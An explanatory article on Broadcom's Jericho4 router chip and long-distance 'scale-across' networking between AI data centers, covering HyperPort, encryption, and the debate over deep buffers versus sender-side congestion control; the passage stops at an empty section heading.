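# Broadcom Jericho4 and "scale-across" networking between AI data centers

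## What Jericho4 is: specifications, HyperPort and encryption

Jericho4 is a router chip for linking AI data centers 100 kilometers or more apart. The American company Broadcom announced it on August 4, 2025, for companies that train the largest AI models and want more processors in one cluster than a single site can power and house. Broadcom (2025) described clusters of more than a million processors across several facilities, each with tens to hundreds of megawatts of power. Five weeks later, Henry Wu, a product marketer at Broadcom, presented a map of American data centers above 10 megawatts in *Jericho4* (Wu, 2025). The map showed each data center as a circle sized by its power capacity, and most of the circles were small and bunched together. Wu said that AI companies take computing capacity wherever they can find it and connect the pieces.

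### Networks for AI training

In an AI cluster, a scale-up network joins chips within a rack or a few racks, closely enough that they can share memory. A scale-out network connects racks across a data center, and a scale-across network connects separate buildings or sites. The term "scale-across" does not appear in Broadcom's release of August 4, 2025. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, popularized it later that month with a competing product, Spectrum-XGS, and by September Wu was using it throughout. Broadcom calls all AI accelerators XPUs, whether they are GPUs or custom chips.

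The traffic on these networks comes largely from training big models. In data parallelism, several copies of a model train at the same time on different data. After each step, every copy has its own update, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, and the copies must combine their updates before they continue. They do this with an operation called all-reduce, which gives each of the N copies the sum of all their updates, g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one update is 2 terabytes. Sending it through a single port of 3.2 terabits per second (Tb/s), the fastest that Jericho4 offers, takes five seconds.

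To move such data quickly, clusters use RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's main processor. RoCE is RDMA over Ethernet, the ordinary standard for local networks. Operators usually run it on a lossless network, where switches don't drop packets because of congestion. In *Broadcom Reveals Ethernet Fabric Router IC for Distributed AI Computing* (Hertz, 2025), Amir Sheffer, who directs a product line at Broadcom, goes further, saying, "RoCE must be lossless, otherwise it doesn't work." To prevent such losses over long links, Broadcom relies on a deep buffer, gigabytes of memory beside the chip that hold packets during congestion.

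### The chip and its family

Jericho4 comes from a line of chips halfway between switches and routers. According to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*, cloud companies balked at the price of the large routers that Cisco, Juniper and Huawei sold for connecting data centers, and persuaded makers of switch chips to add routing functions. One of those makers was Dune Networks, which Broadcom bought in 2009 for $178 million. Jericho4 has a capacity of 51.2 Tb/s, up from 9.6 Tb/s for Jericho2, which was announced in 2018.

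The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometer process. Data enter and leave over serial links that each run at 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Broadcom says these links reach far enough over copper that equipment makers can save power and money by leaving out retimers, the chips that restore a weakened signal.

Broadcom also calls Jericho4 "fully compliant" with the specifications of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that adapts Ethernet to AI and supercomputing. The consortium had published version 1.0 two months earlier. That version defined a transport protocol, congestion control and a modernized form of RDMA, according to *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (Kerner, 2026). Broadcom's statement cannot refer to version 1.1, which added support for scale-up networks and programmable congestion control, because it came out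 in October 2026. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Jericho4 51.2Tbps AI Router Chip Now Shipping with 3.2Tbps HyperPorts* notes that Broadcom claims compliance but does not call the chip an Ultra Ethernet switch. Compliance is a fairly modest claim for a router, since a transport protocol runs mainly on the network cards at each end of a connection.

Jericho4 is the name of both a chip family and one chip within it. That chip is a building block for larger routers, and Wu said that half of its bandwidth goes to outside ports and half to an internal fabric that connects it to other Jericho4 chips. The distributor Mouser's specification, *Broadcom BCM99450 Jericho4 Ethernet Switch Routers* (2025), lists 128 links of 200 Gb/s on the outside and 144 on the fabric side. The outside links total 25.6 Tb/s, half of the headline capacity. The 16 extra links on the fabric side presumably cover the overhead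 of moving packets between chips.

A sister chip for stand-alone routers, which need no fabric, puts its full 51.2 Tb/s on outside ports. It fits in a two-rack-unit box with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s or 32 of 1.6 Tb/s. The chip continues Broadcom's Qumran line. Broadcom (2023) introduced the previous member, Qumran3D, with half that capacity. In August 2025, The Next Platform guessed from pictures of the hardware that the stand-alone version had only 25.6 Tb/s and that the fabric version split its links evenly, 128 and 128. Wu's talk and Mouser's list are better evidence on both points.

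Broadcom's most striking number is that "a single Jericho4 system" scales to 36,000 ports of 3.2 Tb/s, which it calls HyperPorts. The arithmetic is simple:

- One chip has 25.6 Tb/s of outside capacity, and 25.6 ÷ 3.2 = 8 HyperPorts.
- 36,000 HyperPorts ÷ 8 per chip = 4,500 chips.

The Next Platform also arrives at 4,500. The fabric needs Ramon chips, which are a different type, in addition to these. Wu's audience asked what "system" meant here, and the answer was that many separate boxes behave as one router. Each Jericho4 sprays its packets across all the Ramon chips. The hardware schedules traffic from the entry chip to the exit chip and sends packets only when the exit chip has room for them. Servers outside the fabric need no information about how it works and can use simple, cheap network cards.

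Such a system probably does not span 100 kilometers. Wu said that it could extend across different buildings, but Shai Haim of DriveNets, which sells this type of network on Broadcom chips, regards a scheduled fabric over a long-distance link as "architecturally impossible". Haim's *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* describes scheduled fabric within each site and other methods between sites. Both statements can be true if Wu's buildings share a campus. In that case, 36,000 ports is the maximum for a router assembled in one place, and only some of those ports would connect to the long-distance fibers.

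A million accelerators also don't plug directly into one such system. To reach that scale, Wu's approach was to connect large routers in two tiers. If each router has k ports, with half connected to accelerators and half to the second tier, the network can serve k²/2 endpoints. That makes 500,000 endpoints with 1,000 ports of 800 Gb/s per router, or 2 million with 2,000 ports of 400 Gb/s. Hardware scheduling works only within each router, and ordinary Ethernet congestion control manages traffic between them. The Next Platform reports that Broadcom suggests a cheaper design, which uses Tomahawk 6, its main switch chip for scale-out, to connect 250,000 accelerators within each data center and Jericho4 only for the links between data centers. The publication suspects that using Jericho4 throughout the network would cost far more.

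### HyperPort

A HyperPort consists of four 800 Gb/s Ethernet links that act as one port. With four separate links, a router normally chooses a link for each packet using a hash, a short number computed from the addresses in the packet's header. All packets of one flow have the same addresses, so they take the same link and arrive in order. Thousands of small flows spread evenly across the links, but AI training produces a few enormous flows, which often load the links unevenly.

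Wu's example has five flows of 500 Gb/s each and four links of 800 Gb/s each. The flows total 2,500 Gb/s, less than the links' combined capacity of 3,200 Gb/s. But with each flow confined to one link, at least two must share. Together those two carry 1,000 Gb/s, so the router drops the 200 Gb/s that the link can't carry, while each of the other three links has 300 Gb/s to spare. A HyperPort avoids this loss because the sending chip sprays the packets of every flow over all four links, and the receiving chip puts them back in order before passing them on.

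Wu's case is in fact the luckiest outcome of hashing. If the hash assigns flows at random, only 240 of the 1,024 possible assignments spread them this evenly. In all the others more flows collide, and the average loss comes to about 530 Gb/s. Wu also mentioned a single flow of 1.6 Tb/s, half of which is lost on one 800 Gb/s link. The gain from HyperPort therefore depends heavily on the traffic:

| Traffic offered | Delivered with hashing | Delivered with HyperPort | Gain |
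|---|---|---|---|
| Five flows of 500 Gb/s, luckiest hash | 2,300 Gb/s | 2,500 Gb/s | 9% |
| Five flows of 500 Gb/s, average of random hashes | about 1,970 Gb/s | 2,500 Gb/s | 27% |
| One flow of 1.6 Tb/s | 800 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s | 100% |

These idealized cases assume that senders never slow down. On a lossless network, the routers would slow the senders instead of dropping packets, and the wasted capacity would cause delays.

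Broadcom claims a gain in link utilization of "up to 70%", which Hertz says is relative to conventional hashing over several 800 Gb/s ports. Wu said "more than 70%", but neither Wu nor the release describes the traffic behind the figure. Because a link cannot be more than full, hashed links that improve by 70% must have been running at 59% of capacity or less. That is believable for a few very large flows, called elephant flows, but much less so for a well-mixed load.

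Arista Networks, which builds routers around Broadcom's chips, says that a HyperPort can shorten job completion time by 44% compared with load balancing over four separate 800 Gb/s ports (Arista, 2025). In a blog post, Arista says "up to 44%" and limits the claim to high-bandwidth AI flows, again without giving test conditions. If the job consists entirely of data transfer, finishing in 56% of the time means moving data about 1.8 times as fast, which is roughly in line with Broadcom's figure. Real training also involves computation, so a run that spent a quarter of its time waiting for these links would finish about 11% sooner. Both figures are plausible as vendors' best cases.

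HyperPort also has limits. It is not defined by the IEEE, which standardizes Ethernet, or by the industry agreements on optical modules, though its packets are ordinary Ethernet. The receiving chip has to do the reordering, so a buyer presumably needs compatible Broadcom hardware at both ends. HyperPort also eliminates hashing only within each port. Two sites that exchange 100 Tb/s need more than 30 HyperPorts, and the routers must still divide the traffic among them. Hasan Siraj, Broadcom's head of software products, told The Next Platform that having a quarter as many ports makes collisions much less likely.

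### Encryption

A fiber that runs 100 kilometers through public land is much harder to protect than cables inside a building, and the data on it may include training data and updates from which a thief could learn about the model. Jericho4 has on-chip encryption engines for two standards, MACsec and IPsec. Broadcom's release mentions only MACsec, but Wu and Mouser also list IPsec.

MACsec protects traffic on a single link. The routers at its two ends agree on keys, and the sender encrypts everything in each packet after the initial Ethernet header. The receiving router decrypts the packet and, if it has further to go, encrypts it again for the next link. In a white paper on its 7800R4 routers, Arista recommends MACsec for direct connections between data centers. IPsec can protect traffic across several links. The first router encrypts the whole original packet and puts it inside a new one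 addressed to the router at the far end. The routers in between forward the new packet but cannot read the encrypted contents. This suits an operator who cannot afford a dedicated fiber and has to cross someone else's network.

"Line rate on every port" means that the chip can encrypt and decrypt at full speed on all its ports at once, so operators do not have to choose between security and bandwidth or buy separate encryption boxes. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each packet, which is under 1% for the packets of about 4,000 bytes common in RDMA. Products that use the chip may not support everything it can do. Arista advertises full-speed encryption on every port of its R4 platforms, but Pfister, in *Arista announces first 3.2T switch*, found that only one of the 800 Gb/s line card models for the 7800R4 supports it.

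Someone who taps the fiber can still see how much data passes and when. MACsec leaves the Ethernet header readable, and IPsec exposes the addresses of the two routers at the ends of the path. Data-parallel training sends its updates in regular bursts, so an observer could probably recognize a training run and estimate its step length without decrypting anything.

Neither standard protects the machines at each end. The encryption stops at the router, so an intruder who controls a server behind it can read the model there. An intruder in the router itself can read it too, and with MACsec this is true of every router along the way, because each one decrypts the data.

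### Release and products

Broadcom began sampling Jericho4 in early August 2025, as Wu confirmed in September. Sampling means that equipment makers receive early chips so that they can design and test their products. Broadcom's August release said that the chip "is sampling to customers now", but its title was "Broadcom Ships Jericho4". Some of the trade press took the title literally and reported that the chip was commercially available. Siraj told The Next Platform to expect switches and routers in production in the first quarter of 2026.

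Several manufacturers endorsed the release. Nokia was the most specific, describing its 7250 IXR routers as "powered by Jericho4". Arista followed in October 2025 with a version of its 7800R4 chassis that holds up to 128 HyperPorts, due in the first quarter of 2026. The largest chassis has 16 slots, so each would hold eight HyperPorts, the number one Jericho4 provides. Pfister noted that Arista had not yet specified which optical modules or cables would fit the new ports. It is unclear whether the chassis arrived on time. Arista extended the R4 range in November 2026. ServerNews' *Arista представила обновление платформ R4 и оптическое оборудование для распределённых ИИ-систем* (2026), the Russian trade site's report on the extension, covered 800 Gb/s routers and equipment for long optical links, most of it already on sale, but not HyperPort or Jericho4.

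There is even less evidence of the chip in use. Wu said that a customer he did not name was building the world's largest RDMA deployment over 100 kilometers. He also cited Meta, which had used a scheduled fabric to connect zones of 18,000 ports of 800 Gb/s. Meta announced that network in October 2024, before Jericho4 existed, so it supports the general design but provides little evidence about this chip.

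The best-documented scale-across network by late 2026 belongs to WhiteFiber, which rents out GPUs. WhiteFiber joined two data centers in Georgia, 83 kilometers apart, into one cluster. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* explains that power, cooling and space at a single site limit a cluster before the supply of GPUs does. The connection runs over 12 strands of leased fiber, and WhiteFiber opened it to business customers in October 2026, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. Haim gives its capacity as 136 Tb/s in each direction. The routers at the edge of each site have deep buffers that use the same kind of memory as Jericho4, and DriveNets was among the companies that endorsed the chip in 2025. But Haim does not name the chip in these routers, and describes a method of balancing traffic by RDMA connection that does not depend on HyperPort.

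## Deep buffers or sender control: two designs for long links

When congestion builds at one end of a long link, the machines at the other end keep sending data because the congestion signal reaches them late. Broadcom, Cisco and Arista give the router enough memory to hold the excess data. Nvidia argues that switches and network cards should adjust how they send data based on the distance, so that little excess builds up.

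### Why distance requires memory

Congestion begins when data arrive for a port faster than the port can send them. The router queues the extra packets in memory and first tries to slow the traffic with ECN (explicit congestion notification). It marks the headers of passing packets, the receiving server reports the marks to the sending server, and the sender lowers its rate. If the queue keeps growing, the router uses PFC (priority flow control) to instruct the device at the other end of the link to stop sending one class of traffic.

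Either signal takes at least a round trip to relieve the congested router. Light needs 5 microseconds to cross a kilometer of fiber, so 100 kilometers takes half a millisecond each way. Suppose the receiving router sends a pause message. For the first half millisecond the message is still on its way, and the far router continues to transmit. When it stops, the fiber is full of packets, which arrive over the next half millisecond. If its outgoing port is blocked, the receiving router has to hold all of this:

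- 800 Gb/s × 1 ms = 800 megabits, or 100 megabytes (MB), for one port.
- 51.2 Tb/s is 64 such ports, and 64 × 100 MB = 6.4 gigabytes (GB) for a whole chip.

Wu used this per-port figure in September 2025. The total is a worst case, in which every port has a 100-kilometer link and all of them must pause at once while no data leave the buffers. For the version of Jericho4 that gives half its bandwidth to a fabric, the total would be 3.2 GB. But 100 MB covers only the pause. If data arrive at 800 Gb/s and leave at 400 Gb/s, the earlier wait for ECN to take effect adds at least another 50 MB.

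Each 800 Gb/s port needs about 1 MB of buffer per kilometer of link. Ordinary switch chips have only on-chip memory. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 has 165 MB, according to the unofficial reference page *Broadcom Jericho 4 Architecture*, and Cisco's newer G300 has 252 MB, which all its ports share.

| Link length | Round trip | Buffer for one 800 Gb/s port | Buffer for 51.2 Tb/s | Ports that 252 MB could cover |
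|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.01 ms | 1 MB | 64 MB | all 64 |
| 10 km | 0.1 ms | 10 MB | 640 MB | 25 |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 100 MB | 6.4 GB | 2 |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 1 GB | 64 GB | none |

A large buffer also stops pauses from spreading. A router with too little memory has to pause its neighbor. The neighbor's memory then fills and it pauses its own neighbors, so one congested link can halt unrelated traffic across a data center. According to Hertz, Jericho4 can absorb the congestion without passing PFC pauses into the data centers on either side.

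### On-chip memory first, then HBM

Wu said that packets in Jericho4 normally pass through a small buffer on the chip, which keeps delay low, and that the chip uses HBM (high-bandwidth memory, stacked in the same package) only under congestion. Cisco's *Converged Web Scale Switching and Routing Becomes a Reality* (2020) explains why a router needs both. HBM holds over 100 times as much as the on-chip memory, but it is too slow for the router to write every packet to it and read it back. Cisco's chips therefore identify the queues causing the congestion, move only those to HBM, and return them to on-chip memory when the burst has passed. Broadcom has described its method in less detail, but the principle seems to be the same.

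Because of the speed limit, a buffer with room for the 6.4 GB calculated above could still be too slow to accept 51.2 Tb/s at once. If traffic exceeds capacity for long enough, any buffer fills up, and the router must drop packets or keep the senders paused.

Broadcom does not appear to have published how much HBM Jericho4 has. The Next Platform reported only that the buffer has twice the bandwidth of the one on Jericho3-AI, the previous generation. Broadcom says that HBM holds 160 times as much as on-chip memory, but this doesn't reveal Jericho4's capacity because the company already made the same claim for Jericho2. Broadcom's 2023 data sheet for Jericho2 lists 8 GB of HBM and 32 MB on the chip, a ratio of about 250. Even 8 GB would be enough for the worst case at 100 kilometers. Wu also said that the chip could "very easily" support a few hundred kilometers, and at 300 kilometers the worst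 case is 19.2 GB. Nobody outside Broadcom and its customers can check his claim without knowing how much HBM the chip has.

### Nvidia's alternative

Nvidia objects that packet delays vary as these buffers fill and drain. At 800 Gb/s, a packet at the back of a full 100 MB queue waits 1 millisecond, twice as long as it takes to cross 100 kilometers of fiber, while a packet sent slightly later may not wait at all. This variation, called jitter, is especially bad for synchronous training, because every accelerator must wait for the slowest transfer in an all-reduce. Nvidia's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* argues that deep buffers suit telecom companies, which mainly need data to arrive, but not AI.

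Spectrum-XGS, Nvidia's answer, runs on the same switches and ConnectX-8 network cards that the company sells for data centers' internal networks. It covers links longer than 500 meters. When two devices open a connection, the system registers whether they are in the same data center. The switches use this information when choosing routes, and the network cards use it when setting their sending rates. Both also rely on telemetry, a stream of measurements from the network inside and between the sites. Owners can move the equipment between local and long-distance use as needs change, which is a commercial advantage over a specialized router. The cloud company CoreWeave uses the system, according to TechTarget's *Cisco Silicon One touts efficiency breakthrough with AI chip*.

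To test it, Nvidia ran its communication library between sites 10 kilometers apart. All-reduce achieved up to 1.9 times the bandwidth it did over "off-the-shelf Ethernet", and the gain was largest for large messages, which are the most common in training. Nvidia's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) still gave this figure in August 2026. But Nvidia does not say which switches it used for comparison. In its post, it criticizes off-the-shelf switches with deep buffers, but also calls those with shallow buffers unsuitable for long links. If the baseline had shallow buffers, the test shows only that Spectrum-XGS outperforms a design that nobody in this dispute recommends.

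### The reply from the makers of deep-buffer routers

Martin Hull of Arista responded to the argument about delay in SiliconANGLE's *Arista Networks debuts next-gen platforms for AI data centers* (2025). The router forwards a packet immediately and stores it only if the destination is not ready. Dropping the packet instead would delay it far more, Hull says, because the sender must detect the loss and transmit again. In a well-tuned network, then, most traffic never enters the HBM.

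A measurement from WhiteFiber's 83-kilometer link, which has HBM buffers at both ends, supports this. Haim reports a latency of 0.9 milliseconds, and light takes 0.83 milliseconds to make the round trip, so the equipment added about 0.07 milliseconds. This is good evidence against Nvidia's statement that deep-buffer switches are inherently slower, at least by an amount that matters at this distance. It isn't evidence against the complaint about jitter, because that complaint concerns full buffers and the link presumably had little congestion when the latency was measured.

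Cisco gives a different reason for deep buffers. Its P200 chip has the same 51.2 Tb/s capacity as Jericho4 but, unlike Jericho4, has publicly named customers. TechTarget reported that Cisco had begun shipping the P200 and the 8223 router, which uses it, to customers including Alibaba and Microsoft Azure. In 2026, Rakesh Chopra and Bill Gartner of Cisco said that two more hyperscalers, which they did not name, had chosen the P200 for scale-across systems.

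Chopra largely accepts that good sender control can prevent most congestion because AI traffic is predictable, but nobody can predict when a link will fail. In Fierce Network's *Cisco has its own take on how to ‘scale across’*, Chopra called the choice "an 'and'" and said that only deep buffers prevent packet loss during failures. If two 800 Gb/s links carry 600 Gb/s each and one fails, the other receives 1,200 Gb/s of traffic. At least 50 MB piles up in the millisecond or more before ECN slows the senders, which a deep buffer can easily hold. Chopra's claim is still too strong, because packets already heading toward the break are lost under either design.

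### How often bursts outrun the senders

The two camps disagree mostly about how often senders can slow down in time. If they nearly always can, deep buffers are expensive and rarely needed. But no algorithm lets a sender respond to a burst that comes and goes within a round trip, so if such bursts are common, something near the destination has to hold the data.

The most useful analysis is *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026). Three of its nine authors work at Nvidia, yet it concludes that only deep buffering directly absorbs such bursts. It studies a collision common in training, in which updates from another site arrive while accelerators within a site are exchanging a short, intense burst of data. The gaps between bursts last well under a millisecond, so each gap closes before a signal about it can reach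 a distant sender. Sending the two kinds of traffic at different times would avoid the collisions, but training software deliberately overlaps them to keep the accelerators busy.

In a simulation of two sites about 1,000 kilometers apart, an incoming 250 MB transfer competed with a 4 GB local exchange. The switch had an ordinary shallow buffer and prioritized local traffic. It dropped about 91% of the incoming transfer, which then took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8.

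This simulation covers ten times the distance Broadcom advertises, and its result does not scale in proportion to distance. The simulated sender resends lost data after a timeout of 16.8 milliseconds, about 1.7 round trips. According to a simple model in the same paper, losses delay a transfer only if the timeout is longer than the time it takes to send the data. Sending 250 MB at 400 Gb/s takes 5 milliseconds. At 100 kilometers the timeout would fall to about 1.7 milliseconds, so the model predicts no delay for a transfer of that size, although the sender would waste capacity by sending data twice. At that distance, only transfers smaller than about 84 MB would be delayed. The 250 MB transfer would be delayed only beyond about 300 kilometers.

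This rough extrapolation treats one transfer at a time, whereas real training has many, and the slowest holds up the rest. But it suggests that 100 kilometers is close to the boundary, where the answer depends on the size of the transfers and the amount of competing traffic. The paper also gives reason to doubt that RoCE must be lossless, as Broadcom's Sheffer insists. Scazzariello and colleagues say that operators of links between data centers generally accept some loss and recover from it, because a lossless queue would need too much memory. They estimate that the queue for one 400 Gb/s link over 1,000 kilometers would need 500 MB, which agrees with the table above.

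They also object that deep buffers are expensive. Chips with HBM cost much more per port and use a lot of power, and the operator has to buy enough memory to handle occasional collisions. These collisions also occur at switches deep inside the destination site, so a large buffer in the border router helps only if those switches can make the router wait, for example by sending PFC pause signals, which take only microseconds within a building.

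The paper's own proposal, Spillway, puts the memory in a shared pool instead. When a switch would drop a packet from the other site, it diverts the packet to a network card or server with spare memory near the border. That device waits until 30 microseconds pass without another diverted packet, then sends one packet as a test. If the test packet does not come back, the device releases the rest in growing bursts. In simulations this shortened training steps by up to about 5%. A prototype built from Nvidia switches and network cards cut the time of individual transfers by up to 40%. The comparison was with senders that retransmit after a timeout, so the results aren't direct evidence about Spectrum-XGS. But the team included Nvidia engineers, and its design still relies on gigabytes of buffer.

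Meta has combined the two approaches. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network behind the Llama 4 models, which joins over 100,000 GPUs in several nearby buildings. If all the GPUs sent data to other buildings at once, they would produce 2.8 times as much as the links can carry. Deep-buffer switches absorb short bursts, and Meta's communication software prevents lasting congestion by limiting how much unacknowledged data each connection may have in flight. The limit depends on whether the two GPUs share a rack, a zone or a building, and is highest between buildings, where it takes more data in flight to fill the link. Meta does not use DCQCN, the usual scheme for slowing RDMA senders in response to ECN.

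These limits, together with better load balancing and changes to how switches queue packets, reduced the build-up in switch buffers by a factor of ten compared with the training of Llama 3. So distance-aware control delivers much of the benefit Nvidia claims, even when the operator writes it in software. Meta still kept the deep buffers. Its buildings are also close together, so its experience doesn't show how well the limits would work with a millisecond of delay.

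### Tests at 10, 83 and 100 kilometers

Nvidia's test has the same weakness. A port needs a tenth as much buffer over 10 kilometers as over 100, and senders get feedback ten times as fast. A burst of half a millisecond lasts five round trips at 10 kilometers, long enough for senders to react. At 100 kilometers, the burst ends before any sender can react, so the design that performs better at 10 kilometers could easily perform worse at 100.

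WhiteFiber's link is much closer to the distance in question. DriveNets (2026) compared training on GPU racks within one site with training on a pair split between the two sites, and Haim reports that the speed stayed close to the single-site level. Two racks probably used only a fraction of the connection's validated capacity, which was 111.2 Tb/s at the time, so the test may have made little use of the buffers. DriveNets sells the network and ran no comparison with sender control. The test probably didn't use Jericho4 either, since AI Infra Summit's *Scaling AI Clusters across multi-site deployments* (2026) says that DriveNets builds its fabric with Jericho3-AI.

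No independent test of the two designs over the same long link seems to have appeared in 2026. Rakesh Kumar, who leads AI benchmarking at Cisco, wrote that the need for deep buffers depends entirely on distance and on how far traffic can exceed link capacity. That is a cautious position for a company that sells deep-buffer routers. Kumar's laboratory tests links from 100 meters to hundreds of kilometers and has promised to publish data. Sameh Boujelbene, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, told Fierce Network that she expects the market to split between the two designs.

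Broadcom's evidence for its claim about Jericho4 at 100 kilometers is the buffer calculation and a customer that Wu did not name. The calculation is sound, but it shows only how much memory a lossless link may need. To show how well training traffic runs over such a link, Broadcom or a customer would have to publish all-reduce times, including the slowest transfers, measured over 100 kilometers with competing local traffic. Preferably, they would also test Spectrum-XGS on the same fiber.

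## Whether linked sites lift the limit that power sets on AI training

A company that can't get enough power at one site can spread a training run over several if the chips don't spend too long waiting for data from other sites. Suppose two sites 100 kilometers apart each train a copy of a trillion-parameter model and send each other their 2-terabyte (16-terabit) updates after every step. Fiber carries both transfers at once, so the exchange takes 5 seconds over one HyperPort, or about 0.6 seconds over the full outside capacity of one Jericho4, which is 25.6 Tb/s.

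The round trip of 1 millisecond hardly matters beside either figure, and at 1,000 kilometers it is still only 10 milliseconds. The length of a training step matters much more. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports steps of about 20 seconds at Meta. If every chip stood idle during the exchange, the exchange would lengthen such a step by 25% over one HyperPort and by 3% over eight. In practice, training software avoids much of this delay by sending the updates for some layers while the chips are still calculating others.

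Data parallelism tolerates distance because the sites exchange updates only once per step. Tensor parallelism does not, because it splits each layer across several chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 such exchanges for each small batch of data, counting the pass forward through the layers and the pass back. At 100 kilometers each exchange takes at least half a millisecond, however much bandwidth the link has, which adds up to at least 0.1 seconds per small batch. If a step consists of 50 small batches, one after another, the chips wait at least 5 seconds per step at 100 kilometers and 50 seconds at 1,000 kilometers.

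Pipeline parallelism falls in between. Each site holds a consecutive group of layers and passes its results to the next site once per small batch. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 Huawei chips at three sites, linked by 120 kilometers of fiber with a total bandwidth of 3.2 Tb/s. Its software starts further batches while waiting for the next site, which takes extra memory. It cut the share of time chips sat idle by up to 79% and the time per step by about 9%.

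### From nearby buildings to distant regions

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, works out how a training run could reach 10 gigawatts (GW). The plan puts 23 data centers near gas power plants in the eastern United States that each have 300 to 800 megawatts (MW) to spare, and joins the sites with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. About 3.7 million GPUs train a model with 72 trillion parameters for 100 days. Each training step takes 4.8 seconds. With 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, exchanging updates takes 0.22 seconds, and the length of the fiber accounts for only about a tenth of that. Even if the exchange never overlaps with computation, the run takes at most five days longer.

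Carrying six petabits per second takes 1,875 HyperPorts. Each site has two neighbors, so it needs 3,750 HyperPorts, or about 470 Jericho4 chips. That is about a tenth of Broadcom's stated maximum for a single system.

Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centers. This is probably too low. The estimate covers fiber and switches but has no separate item for the optical modules that drive the long links. The design needs about 345,000 of these modules, each running at 800 Gb/s. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion and bring the network to about 4% of construction costs. Epoch also bases its estimate on Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 switch, which has too little memory for lossless links over the average distance of about 210 kilometers between neighboring sites. A real network would need more expensive deep-buffer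 routers or very good control of sending rates. Even so, the network would cost little compared with the $150 billion of GPU racks.

The design depends more heavily on the batch size, the amount of text the model processes in each step. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a critical size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch estimates this critical size at 1.1 billion tokens (word fragments), extrapolating from published experiments. DeepSeek-V3, which trained on far less text, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, a step on Epoch's cluster would last under 0.3 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would nearly double the training time unless software could run the exchange during computation.

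Meta has come closest to this scale in practice, but over much shorter distances. Salpekar and colleagues used 98,000 GPUs in four nearby buildings to train 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters. Each copy stays within one building, and only the exchange of updates between copies crosses between buildings, where delay is 30 times as high as within a rack. The design is mainly meant to handle hardware failures. At this scale something fails every 18 minutes and a full restart takes 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Meta's software lets the other 11 copies continue while the broken one recovers, which raises the share to an estimated 80%. The same method should help with distant sites, since a cut fiber would then interrupt only one site's copies instead of the whole run. Meta could run only one short test at full scale, and checked the effect on model quality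 with 256 GPUs.

The best evidence for training over long distances is a test by Nvidia. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then split the same number of GPUs between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The split cluster kept over 96% of the original speed. Each site first summed its own updates so that only the totals had to travel between sites, and the software sent them in chunks during computation. The round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice what 1,000 kilometers of fiber requires, so the cable route was probably indirect. Nvidia doesn't give the link's bandwidth, so the cost of such a result is hard to estimate. The test was also smaller than Meta's, which used 32 times as many GPUs.

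*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, May 2026) seems to contradict Nvidia. It simulates two data centers with up to 8,192 GPUs between them. On Nvidia's H100 chips, training a model with 175 billion parameters took about 26 times as long at 1,000 kilometers as at 300 meters. The paper recommends distances of 10 to 100 kilometers. But the simulated sites exchange updates separately for every layer. With 96 layers and a round trip of 10 milliseconds, that could add about a second of waiting per step, which would be severe for a step of 40 milliseconds but minor for one of 20 seconds. The result therefore supports exchanging updates in large batches, as Nvidia did, more than it supports keeping sites close together. The researchers work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and they found that faster, hollow-core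 fiber reduces the slowdown to a factor of 17.

Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross*, emulated two data centers in software, with a round trip of 22 milliseconds between them. Four workers trained a model with only 82 million parameters, and each batch took 5 to 11 seconds. Low bandwidth explains most of that time. The effective speed between sites was about 0.8 Gb/s, a four-thousandth of a HyperPort's, and at that speed the usual form of all-reduce takes 4.7 seconds to combine the 312 megabytes of updates. These timings are a poor guide to frontier training. Their test of a broken link is more useful. The network took 180 seconds to find another route with default settings and 0.11 seconds with fast failure detection.

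Microsoft has built the most ambitious link, which joins its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The sites are about 1,100 kilometers apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, and that the company added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Both sites were running by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the Atlanta site has 636 MW of IT power, which covers computing equipment but not cooling. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gives 369 MW for the first building and projects 2,263 MW for the whole site in 2028. Lehr's *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (2026) reports that local officials have approved up to 15 data centers.

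Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports a single training job, but the company does not appear to have named a model it trained across both locations. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GPUs in a single network, probably in Arizona, according to the researcher Glenn Lockwood. SemiAnalysis reports that Google has trained individual models across several data centers since Gemini 1 Ultra. Epoch AI describes the ones used for Gemini 2.5 as nearby buildings, so Google's experience, like Meta's, doesn't show that training works between regions.

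### Whether single campuses can grow fast enough

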